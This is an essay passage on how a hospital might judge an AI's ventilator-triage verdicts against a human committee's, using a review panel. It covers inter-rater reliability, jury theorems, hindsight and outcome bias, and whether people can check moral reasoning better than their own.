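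In *When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently judged whether chatbots had broken professional ethical rules in 100 simulated mental-health conversations. They agreed on 92 per cent. Chance alone would have produced about 53 per cent, so kappa was a high 0.83. The rules came from Chinese laws and professional codes, so the experts could agree that a chatbot had broken a rule even if they disagreed about whether the rule was a good one.

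Experts can disagree even when they follow the same written guidelines. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts to judge which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. They reached only "slight to fair" agreement, which usually means a kappa between 0 and 0.4. The AI auditor's apparent accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the reference standard.

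OpenAI's October 2025 review of ChatGPT fell in between. Psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 responses in serious mental-health situations, and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If chance agreement was about 50 per cent, that is a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54.

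*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.3 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.667 between the majority verdict of its experts and an automated judge. These figures don't show how much the experts agreed with one another, because a majority verdict looks the same whether they were unanimous or split by one vote.

High percentage agreement can also hide the most important failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which clinicians and an AI judge disagree on ten of 100 medical notes. The judge passes five notes that the clinicians call unsafe and flags five that they call safe. If the clinicians call 50 notes unsafe, the judge catches 45 of them, but if they call only five unsafe, it misses them all. Agreement is 90 per cent in both cases, but kappa falls from 0.80 to about −0.05. A panel could similarly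 show high agreement and still miss an AI's rare, outrageous verdicts.

Abou Mrad and colleagues also distinguish disagreements that reveal a mistake from those that careful clinicians can defend. Reviewers who differ about whether a note mentions an emergency instruction should look again, because that question has one answer. Whether the note is complete enough may not have one answer, so they would keep disagreement about it as information. In the ventilator case, reviewers who differ about when the man arrived should reread the file. Pressing them to agree on how much future years should count would only conceal their disagreement.

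### How many reviewers a panel needs

Researchers often measure the reliability of ratings on a scale with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance.

In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 trained internists review 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, for a total of 383 reviews. The internists rated whether better care could have prevented each death, which seems a more factual question than who should have had a ventilator. The reliability of two reviewers together was 0.34, which implies about 0.2 for one reviewer. Roughly four-fifths of the variation in a single internist's ratings therefore came from something other than differences between the deaths.

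Averaging several reviewers helps. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of the mean of *k* reviewers when each has reliability *r*:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Averaging reviewers' ratings improves reliability because independent errors partly cancel. If the cases differ with a variance of 1 and each reviewer's errors have a variance of 4, one reviewer's reliability is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging 16 reviewers leaves the variance between cases at 1 but reduces the error variance to 4/16 = 0.25, so reliability rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8, a common target.

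| Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the mean of five | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 3 |

If the hospital's reviewers are like Hayward and Hofer's internists, its panel of five has a reliability of only 0.56. Asking a clearer question may be easier than finding more reviewers, since raising individual reliability from 0.2 to 0.4 would reduce the number needed per case by ten. The panel's four-to-one vote for the AI is not very strong evidence either, because five people voting by coin toss would give the AI at least four votes 19 per cent of the time.

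The hospital needs a large panel only if it wants to know about one particular pair of patients. When it wants an average rating over many cases, errors also cancel across cases. With the variances above, 100 reviews give a standard error of 0.22 if each of 100 cases gets one reviewer, and 0.30 if each of 20 cases gets five. The hospital would have to divide the reviews among many people, because one harsh reviewer reading all 100 cases would shift the whole average.

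Averaging does not remove an error that all the reviewers share. If five doctors learned from the same teacher to underrate older patients' chances, their average estimate will be too low, and adding a sixth doctor with the same training will not correct it. The shared bias may even raise measured reliability, because it makes the reviewers' judgments more alike. If the AI has the same bias, the panel will probably endorse its mistakes.

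### When a majority is likely to be right

The corresponding result for votes is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each voter independently chooses the right one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. With *p* = 0.6, the majority in a group of five is right 68 per cent of the time, and in a group of 15 it is right 79 per cent of the time. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With *p* = 0.4, the figures are 32 and 21 per cent.

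Hasday thinks that judges meet the condition on *p* because governments select them for their legal expertise. If they did worse than chance, he notes, courts might as well flip coins. The credentials problem weakens this argument for a moral panel, and agreement among the members does not show that they do better than chance. Two independent reviewers will agree in 74.5 per cent of cases, about as often as OpenAI's clinicians did, whether each is right 85 per cent of the time or wrong 85 per cent of the time.

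Independence is also hard to secure. Suppose each panel member is right in 70 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84 per cent of the time, and a large enough panel is almost always right. Suppose instead that a fifth of the cases contain something that misleads everyone, and that each member is right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest. Each member is still right in 70 per cent of cases, but a majority of five is right only 79 per cent of the time, and no panel of any size can be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

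Hasday proposes small, ideologically diverse panels for appellate courts. Judges who think alike are more likely to follow one another, and in a large group some may leave the work to their colleagues. The hospital can also collect votes before the panel members talk. Discussion lets them exchange reasons, but it may lead them to converge on a mistake, as Abou Mrad and colleagues warn about panels of AI judges.

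A simple vote ignores how sure each panel member is. Hasday gives the example of three judges, two of whom would each grant a motion with a probability of two-thirds, while the third is certain to deny it. If each judge's more likely vote is counted, the motion is granted two to one. But if a court assigned the case to one of the three at random, the chance of a denial would be five in nine. Hasday prefers random assignment in theory, but worries that it may give too much influence to the more predictable judges. On a moral panel, the most predictable member may be the most dogmatic.

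### Who should have a seat

According to Cholbi, the philosopher Julia Driver distinguishes between people who are good at reaching correct moral judgments, people who act well, and people who understand the nature of morality. An ethicist is trained mostly in understanding morality, while a good nurse may act well without knowing much moral theory. The hospital wants people who judge well, and neither a doctorate nor years on the ward guarantees that.

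Practitioners know what a ward can do at short notice, which an outside ethicist may not. But they may share the committee's habits or work alongside its members. Cholbi cites the adage that a lawyer who represents himself has a fool for a client. Experts may be less reliable than usual when they have a stake in the matter, as doctors do when they review colleagues.

Former patients and their families can tell the panel how a rule feels to the people it disadvantages. Older people may object to counting future years for reasons that healthy 45-year-old professionals would not think of. These groups also have a stake in the outcome. ImpactBench invites both affected communities and experts to propose criteria for judging AI, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that one group may contest another's criteria.

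A mixed panel makes an overall approval rate harder to interpret. If every doctor prefers the AI's verdicts and every patient representative prefers the committee's, a panel of six doctors and four representatives gives the AI 60 per cent approval, while a panel of four doctors and six representatives gives it 40. The hospital should therefore publish the results for each group separately.

The public may not accept the authority of even a well-chosen panel. Volokh's test for robot judges depends on outside experts, such as retired judges, and Hasday objects that Americans have often refused to accept such "blue ribbon" panels as the real experts. Critics complain that nobody elected the members. Partly for this reason, he would rather score robot judges against higher courts, whose authority the legal system already accepts. He cites Justice Robert Jackson's remark that the Supreme Court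 is infallible only because it is final. A hospital could similarly use an ethics body whose rulings already bind it. This would make the panel's verdicts harder to dispute but no more likely to be right.

Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers. She rejects the view that an expert's word replaces the listener's own reasons. On that view, someone who accepted a pastor as a moral authority would have to believe him if he said that women are morally inferior to men. A hospital that treated the panel as advisers would ask for its reasons along with its votes, and would still have to decide for itself whether the AI had the better answer.

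## How knowing the outcome changes the panel's judgment

The panel in the ventilator case read the file six months after the decision, when the hospital knew what had happened to both patients. Suppose the doctors had put the man's chance of surviving on the ventilator at 70 per cent and the woman's at 60, and that the man died on the fourth day. His death could lower a reviewer's opinion of the committee in three ways.

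The reviewer may show hindsight bias, believing that the man's chance of survival was never as high as 70 per cent and that the committee should have realised this. She may instead show outcome bias, accepting the figure but still thinking worse of the decision than if he had lived. Or she may agree that the committee decided as well as it could have, but blame it more because he died. Philosophers call this moral luck, meaning luck that seems to change how much blame a person deserves.

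Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made moral luck a standard problem in ethics. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), illustrate it with Sally and John, who both drive home after drinking too much. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John gets home without incident. Many people feel Sally is more to blame. Most also believe that people are responsible only for what they can control, and the two drivers controlled the same things.

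Hindsight bias and outcome bias are errors, but belief in moral luck could be a considered view and a correct one. The hospital doesn't need to settle that question, because it wants to know which verdict was better given what the committee and the AI could have known. Its form should therefore not include a question about whether anyone was at fault.

### The first experiments

Research on hindsight bias began with Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real events, one of them a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account had four possible endings, such as a British victory or a stalemate. Some students read only the account, while others were also told which ending had supposedly occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been. In all 24 comparisons, students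 told that an ending had occurred thought it more likely than students told no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, the gap was still 9.2 points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students read in the account of the war that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, knowing that the man died could make an old heart problem look like the most important line in his file, so it might change reviewers' reasons as well as their votes.

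Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and a Cohen's *d* of 0.60 (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes, concluded that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. A hospital should therefore not assume any particular degree of bias in its own panel.

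Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told participants the risk so that any effect of the outcome would not depend on misjudging it. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

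Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.10). When the patient decided for himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). Failure thus lowered the rating more when someone had decided for another person, as a triage committee always does.

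Only 44 participants in this study said that outcomes should not count, and they also showed the bias (*d* = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant that outcomes definitely should count. A hospital that wants reviewers to ignore outcomes may therefore first have to persuade them that they should. Aiyer and colleagues used only one scenario. Every participant also learned an outcome, so the results do not show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

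### Moral judgments before and after

Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer, in *Moral Hindsight* (2017), tested whether knowing the outcome changes moral judgments. They wrote six dilemmas in which an expert or a government could prevent one harm but might cause another as a side effect. In one, a government could grow genetically modified corn to prevent a famine, but the corn might cause allergies and destroy food chains. The other dilemmas concerned a flu vaccine, breast cancer screening, threatening a kidnapper with pain, a dam and a state loan. Each of the 671 participants judged one dilemma. About a third did not know whether the side effect would occur, and the rest learned either that it had occurred or that it had not.

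| What participants knew | Called the action impermissible | Average estimate of the chance of the side effect |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 31% | 45.7% |
| The side effect occurred | 43% | 61.3% |
| The side effect did not occur | 19% | 28.5% |

If a panel of five reviewers voted independently and judged as these participants did, a majority would find the same action permissible 95 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 63 per cent of the time after a bad one.

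The researchers told participants to estimate the chance of the side effect as if they did not know the outcome, so the shift in the last column is a clear failure to follow that instruction. The researchers gave no such instruction for the moral question, and some participants may have thought the outcome was relevant to it.

The moral effect appeared only among the 274 participants who gave a trade-off between costs and benefits as their main reason. The other 397 also misjudged the chance of the side effect, but their moral judgments did not shift. In the ventilator case, a distorted survival estimate could change the vote of a reviewer who compares expected years of life, but not the vote of one who thinks the machine should go to whoever arrived first. Knowing the outcome could therefore swing a panel's majority by influencing only the members who weigh costs against benefits. However,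 participants picked their main reason after making their judgment, so that reason may not have produced it.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2022) reports ten experiments, with 2,043 participants, on the steps by which an outcome affects blame. In the main scenario, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She paid for flood protection in earlier years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. The river stays low in one version and floods in the other, killing a worker and his two children.

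Participants who read about the flood thought it had been more likely (*d* = 0.66), agreed more that the farmer should have been aware of a substantial risk (*d* = 0.61), and blamed her more (*d* = 0.70). Their judgments of risk and negligence statistically accounted for nearly all the extra blame. People who thought the flood had been likely had good reason to call the farmer careless, so their error was in estimating how likely it had been. The flood also had a very large effect on how much punishment participants thought she deserved (*d* = 1.18), but judgments of risk and negligence accounted for only about a third of that effect.

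Kneer and Skoczeń showed another group both versions side by side to find out whether people endorse these differences. The effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.49 and the effect on punishment from 1.18 to 0.63, and most participants blamed the lucky and unlucky farmers equally. Kneer and Machery had earlier found the same using a story about a mother who leaves a two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes. When participants compared a mother whose child drowned with one whose child was unharmed, 87 per cent blamed them equally and 96 per cent judged their actions equally permissible, but only 64 per cent gave them equal punishment.

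Most people do not blame the unlucky person more once they compare the lucky and unlucky cases, and Kneer and Machery conclude from this that there is no real puzzle of moral luck. The result does not establish this, because people who see both cases together may simply want to look consistent, and majority agreement does not settle a philosophical question. The result is still useful to the hospital because its reviewers will know only one outcome for each decision, and may make judgments they would reject if they could see the alternative.

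### Whether experts resist the effect

Most of the participants so far were students or paid survey-takers. Caplan, Posner and Cheney ran an experiment much closer to the hospital's review in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991). They asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. They also wrote a second version of each case, identical except for the severity of the injury. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

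Knowing the outcome evidently influenced these reviewers, even though they were specialists judging the kind of work they did themselves. The experiment does not show whether they misjudged the risk or held the injury against the anesthesiologist directly. The distinction matters little to the hospital, because either would lower the approval rate of whoever happened to have the worse results.

Courts constantly face this problem, because harm has usually occurred by the time they decide whether someone took reasonable care. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave one group evidence about whether a city should take precautions against a future flood. Three-quarters of the group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions. Other participants considered parallel evidence in a mock trial set after a flood, and a majority found the city negligent for not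 taking them.

Hindsight also biases professional judges. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) described the same case to 167 federal magistrate judges but told them different results on appeal. When asked which result had been most likely beforehand, the judges tended to choose the one they had been told. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) found the same bias in judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

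Judges did better at one task, deciding whether the police had probable cause for a search, meaning sufficient legal grounds. In a study Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich published in 2011, about 900 judges ruled on this question, some before the search and others after it had turned up incriminating evidence. Knowing about the evidence seemed to raise their estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed, but it made little difference to their rulings.

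Participants in *Moral Hindsight* who did not weigh costs against benefits also gave distorted estimates but stable verdicts. The judges' rulings on probable cause plausibly stayed stable because they could draw on a large body of precedent, while negligence calls for a more open comparison of risks and costs. A hospital could seek similar protection by giving its panel detailed allocation rules to apply. But the panel would then mostly check whether the AI and the committee had followed hospital policy, and it would give an AI no credit for noticing a flaw in that policy.

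### When an outcome is fair evidence

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, note that experienced decision-makers can be hard to convince that the bias is real, because it is easy to confuse with learning from experience. Some changes of mind after an outcome are in fact reasonable. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a treatment carried a risk of 10 per cent or of 30 per cent, and the patient comes to harm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk was 30 per cent is now

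(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75.

Her overall estimate of the risk should rise from 20 per cent to 25. If the patient had escaped harm, it should have fallen to about 19. These changes are modest, given that she began with considerable doubt. If she had known from the start that the risk was 10 per cent, the harm should not have changed her estimate, because a 10 per cent risk leads to harm one time in ten even when it is well worth taking.

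A better estimate of the risk may still have no bearing on the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey separate what only the decider knew, what only the reviewer knows, and what both know. Only the reviewer knows the outcome, so nobody could have used it when making the decision. It can still be evidence about the decision if the decider may have known something that the reviewer does not. Perhaps the doctors on the ward noticed that the man was getting weaker and never wrote it down. His death makes this somewhat more likely, and if they did notice, that would be a reason to question their choice. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* makes a similar point about courts, where a bad outcome can indicate a bad decision.

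Outcomes are fairer evidence about the committee than about the AI, because committee members could walk to the bedside and see things that are missing from the file. If the AI worked only from that file, it made no such observations, so the man's death can't be evidence of them. An exception would be an AI that detects patterns in the test results that no reviewer can see. Good outcomes might then be the main reason to trust a recommendation that looks odd to reviewers.

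Outcomes are much more informative when there are many of them. If the AI puts the risk at 10 per cent in each of 100 similar cases, about 10 patients should come to harm. If 30 do, its estimates are almost certainly too low. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck to learn what proportion are red, which works over a series of draws but is pointless if the proportion is already known.

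A statistician can make this check for the AI and the committee without involving the panel, but it tests only their forecasts. An AI with perfect survival estimates could still choose the wrong patient because it gives too much weight to future years of life, and the check would not reveal that mistake however many deaths were recorded.

### The outcome nobody sees

The hospital carried out only the committee's verdict, so it will never learn how the woman would have fared with the ventilator or the man without it. Even with complete follow-up, the panel has to compare a real outcome with an imagined one.

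In another experiment, Baron and Hershey avoided this problem by using bets. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, and he would learn the result of the bet either way. Participants rated his decision to take the $200 on a scale from −30 to 30. The average was 15.1 if the bet would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Participants therefore rated the same decision differently depending on the result of the bet he rejected, which he could not have predicted.

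In the hospital case, reviewers have to imagine what would have happened if the rejected option had been chosen. The doctors estimated that the woman had a four in ten chance of dying even on the ventilator, but after the man's death, reviewers can easily imagine that she would have recovered.

While people make the final decision, outcome bias will help the AI when their choices turn out badly and hurt it when they turn out well. Suppose that reviewers who don't know the outcomes would prefer the AI's verdict in half of the cases where it disagrees with the committee. Reviewers who do know them prefer it in 40 per cent of these cases when the patient the committee chose survives, and in 60 per cent when that patient dies. On a ward where 80 per cent of the chosen patients survive, reviewers who know the outcomes will prefer the AI in 44 per cent of cases. On a ward where 30 per cent survive,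 they will prefer it in 54 per cent. The AI would seem worse than the committee on the first ward and better on the second, although it was equally good on both.

### Small risks of serious harm

Outcomes are especially misleading when one decision-maker accepts small risks of serious harm and the other avoids them. Suppose an AI recommends sending certain patients home early, each at a 2 per cent risk of death, while doctors would keep them in hospital. If the hospital follows the AI's advice in 20 cases, there is a 67 per cent chance that nobody dies. The panel would then see 20 people who got home sooner with no apparent harm. It would probably endorse the AI's verdicts, even if a few extra days at home nowhere near justified a 2 per cent risk of death.

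A larger review can have the opposite effect. In 200 cases, the chance of at least one death is about 98 per cent. Suppose the same patients would each have had a 3 per cent risk of a fatal infection in hospital, so the AI was right to send them home. The panel would expect to see about four deaths that followed the AI's advice, but it could not see the six or so that would have happened in hospital.

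An AI that many hospitals use is more likely than any single committee to have a disaster on its record. Imagine that ten committees each decide 20 of these cases and one AI decides 200, all accepting the same 2 per cent risk of death in each case. Six or seven of the committees will probably have no deaths, while the AI will almost certainly have some. Comparisons between the AI and a typical committee should therefore use the death rate, which has the same expected value for both.

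None of the experiments described here involved decisions made by a machine, so they don't show whether reviewers would judge an AI more or less harshly than a person after a bad outcome.

### What to tell the panel

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias is easy but does not seem to work. *I knew it all along* recounts a 1977 study in which Fischhoff told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but it persisted. Kneer and Skoczeń tried three other remedies on the case of the strawberry farmer. One group estimated the risk of a flood before learning what had happened. Another read both possible endings before learning which was real. A third read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5 per cent.

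| What participants did or saw | Effect on estimated risk (*d*) | Effect on blame (*d*) | Effect on punishment (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome, no remedy | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk first | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both endings first | not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read the expert's figure | 0.10, not significant | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Kneer and Skoczeń judge that the expert's figure worked best. It removed any significant effect on estimated risk and negligence and left only a small one on blame. Reading both endings also helped, and in this scenario it reduced the effect on punishment more than the expert's figure did. Making an estimate in advance helped least. The researchers repeated all five experiments with a driver who speeds through a crossroads and got similar results. Even the best remedy was imperfect, because more than half the participants who read the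 expert's figure still put the chance of a flood above 5 per cent.

The hospital could use this remedy by adding survival estimates to the file, based only on what doctors knew that night. Someone independent would have to produce them, because if the AI did, it would help set the standard by which the panel judged the AI's verdict. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that an expert's figure strongly influences the people who read it, so courts should choose such experts carefully.

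The simplest remedy is to end the file at the moment of decision, so that the panel never learns of an outcome, such as a death, that it might hold against the decider. Leaving out the later notes also makes it harder to guess which verdict came from the AI. Courts respond differently, by giving the decider some benefit of the doubt, but they still know the outcome.

If the file ends before the outcome, reviewers can't use the outcome as a hint that the committee overlooked something it could have seen. They may also miss a consideration that only the outcome would have brought to mind. For example, a panel that approves of sending patients home early might not think to ask whether they have anyone to look after them. Learning that a few were readmitted would prompt the question.

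The hospital can recover much of this by holding the review in two stages. Reviewers would first vote without knowing the outcome, and those votes would count towards the comparison between the AI and the committee. They would then learn the outcome and say whether it revealed anything that the committee or the AI should have considered. Any second vote should be excluded from the comparison, because committing to an estimate in advance did little to protect participants in the flood experiment from being influenced by the outcome. The procedure does not address changes in the reviewers' values between the decision and the review.

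Reviewers can also infer outcomes from the way the hospital selects cases. If it sends them only decisions that led to a complaint or a death, they will know before they open a file that something went wrong. Baron and Hershey observe that people seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. The hospital would have to include a random sample of decisions that turned out well and keep the panel from knowing which files came from that sample.

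## Whether checking a moral verdict is easier than reaching one

A panel that never learns what happened to the patients has to judge the AI and the committee by the file and the justifications each gave. If the AI's moral judgment is better than the panel members' own, they will have to recognise good verdicts that they would not have reached themselves. People manage this in many fields because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap.

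### Answers that are easy to check

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. The checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. They don't need to know how the solver found the answer or whether the solver is honest. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second.

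Computer-checked proofs do the same for mathematics. The author writes the proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program confirms each step. Such a proof is a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. The program cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant to prove. A person has to judge that by reading the statement, which is usually much less work than following the proof.

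Some answers are no easier to check than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that some claims take far longer to check than to make. Recommending a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, for example, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check, and the first is that everyone agrees what a good answer is.

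The ventilator verdict looks more like the diet than the sudoku. A coin toss can produce the verdict "give it to the woman", and a reviewer can't tell from those words alone whether it is right. If a moral verdict has a certificate, it must be in the justification.

### The parts of a verdict

Suppose the AI gives the following justification for choosing the woman over the man. He arrived two hours before her. He has a 70 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator and would then live about 12 more years, while she has a 60 per cent chance and would live about 45. Neither is likely to survive without it. Her additional years outweigh his earlier arrival and better chance. The panel can check each of these claims separately.

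| Part of the verdict | How the panel could check it | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as arrival times | Compare them with the records | The records may be wrong |
| Predictions, such as chances of survival | Compare many predictions with what happened | Says little about a single patient |
| People affected | Look for anyone the justification ignores | Cannot show that the list is complete |
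| Consistency with like cases | Compare verdicts in similar cases | Does not show which verdict is wrong |
| Considerations left out | Search for them | Cannot show that nothing is missing |
| Weights given to considerations | Find the weights at which the verdict would change | Does not show which weights are right |

Omissions are hard to check because a justification can be accurate in every statement and still leave out something decisive. For example, an AI might justify giving a ventilator to a woman over another patient without mentioning a third patient, who will need it after surgery the next morning, when the woman will probably still be using it. A reviewer who is told about the third patient can confirm the surgery in a minute from the theatre schedule. But to certify that the AI left out nothing important, the reviewer would have to think of everything that might have mattered,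 and failing to find an omission doesn't prove there wasn't one.

Weights resist checking for a different reason. The panel can see exactly how much the AI counted future years, but has nothing to compare the figure with. It can at least work out how much depends on it. Suppose that saving a life counts for 1 and each further year the patient would live adds *w*. The man's expected score is 0.7 × (1 + 12*w*) and the woman's is 0.6 × (1 + 45*w*). The two are equal when

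*w* = 0.1 / 18.6 ≈ 0.005.

If a year adds more than about half a per cent of the value of saving a life, the woman scores higher. Reviewers who want to count future years but disagree about how much may therefore agree that her score is higher. The remaining dispute would be over whether to count the years at all and how much priority to give the man for arriving first. With *w* at 0.02, he scores 0.87 and she scores 1.14, so arriving two hours earlier would have to count for more than a quarter of the value of saving a life to change the result.

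This calculation helps a panel by narrowing the disagreement and making it easier to see, but it cannot resolve what remains. If one member thinks that counting future years is unfair to old people and another thinks that ignoring those years is a waste, neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

### Recognising reasoning better than one's own

Some people are nevertheless optimistic about checking philosophical work as a whole. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. The 2026 essay, written while the blogger was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, uses the example of Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the last century. Many more people can tell that Parfit's work is very good than could have written it.

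The essay's "escalating ladder" plan relies on this. Human philosophers grade AIs on their philosophical competence, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. Each grader only has to recognise work slightly above its own level. Graders should mark the quality of the reasoning without rewarding agreement with their own views, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion may indicate faulty reasoning. Developers could also run several ladders with different models and put more trust in the conclusions that the ladders converge on.

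Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, makes a similar but more modest proposal. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026), he suggests drawing on the best human ability to evaluate philosophical reasoning, including reasoning no human could have produced, before moving on to more powerful methods.

The Parfit example is not enough to support the ladder. Philosophers who admire Parfit's work often reject his conclusions, and they admire some of his opponents just as much. They can evidently recognise skill in argument, but that has not shown them who is right. Bentham's Bulldog raises this problem too: an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, so the ladder could lead in several directions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that enough competence in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true, and enough competence in philosophy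 may also let them see which moral theories are true. But biologists also had fossils and breeding experiments, which anyone who doubted the theory could examine.

Errors can also accumulate across generations of graders. If each generation has a 90 per cent chance of picking a real improvement over something that only looks like one, the chance that ten successive steps are all improvements is about 35 per cent. Later graders might catch some of the mistakes, but they are less likely to catch one they learned from earlier graders, such as a preference for ingenious arguments over sound ones.

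Even so, the hospital's panel could compare justifications, and it might reasonably conclude that the AI's is better argued than anything its own members would have written. That would be evidence that the AI's verdict is better supported, which is part of what superhuman moral judgment means here, but weaker evidence that the woman should have had the ventilator.

### An experiment on recognising wiser values

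Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, offer some experimental support for the idea that people can judge moral thinking beyond their own. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and a user who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had carried.

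GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider when it answered. It steered them away from slogans and towards what they attend to when making their own choices, and summarised the result on a "values card". One card was about encouraging people to make their own choices, and another was about helping them find someone with more life experience. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card, including people who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

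Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who switched from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. The median participant took 15 minutes.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. At the end, participants saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that their own was ranked fairly.

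Klingefjord and colleagues infer from these endorsements that people, or weaker AI systems, can evaluate the moral reasoning of a stronger system. They hope a superintelligent AI could one day add values and arrows to such a graph for people to check.

The experiment does not establish this. Participants judged values that came from other members of the public, not from a much stronger reasoner. A value counted as wiser because participants had voted for it, and there was no separate measure of wisdom to check their votes against. The question about fairness was also a weak test, because a person may accept second place in a vote as fair without believing that the winner was wiser.

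Another difficulty is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. A better test would include stories for both directions of the same change. If one group agreed that moving from the first value to the second made someone wiser, and another group agreed just as readily about the reverse, both groups would mostly be judging GPT-4's storytelling. The near absence of loops is evidence against this, but only to the extent that GPT-4 proposed changes in both directions.

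One result bears more directly on the claim about weaker judges. The value that came up most often among women who had had or considered an abortion, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the ranking as the researchers added more participants' votes. These women had relevant experience that most voters lacked, so the voters may have recognised a better answer than their own. But this was one value on one question, and it slipped slightly in the ranking when the researchers counted direct votes instead of using PageRank.

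### Where the gap may close

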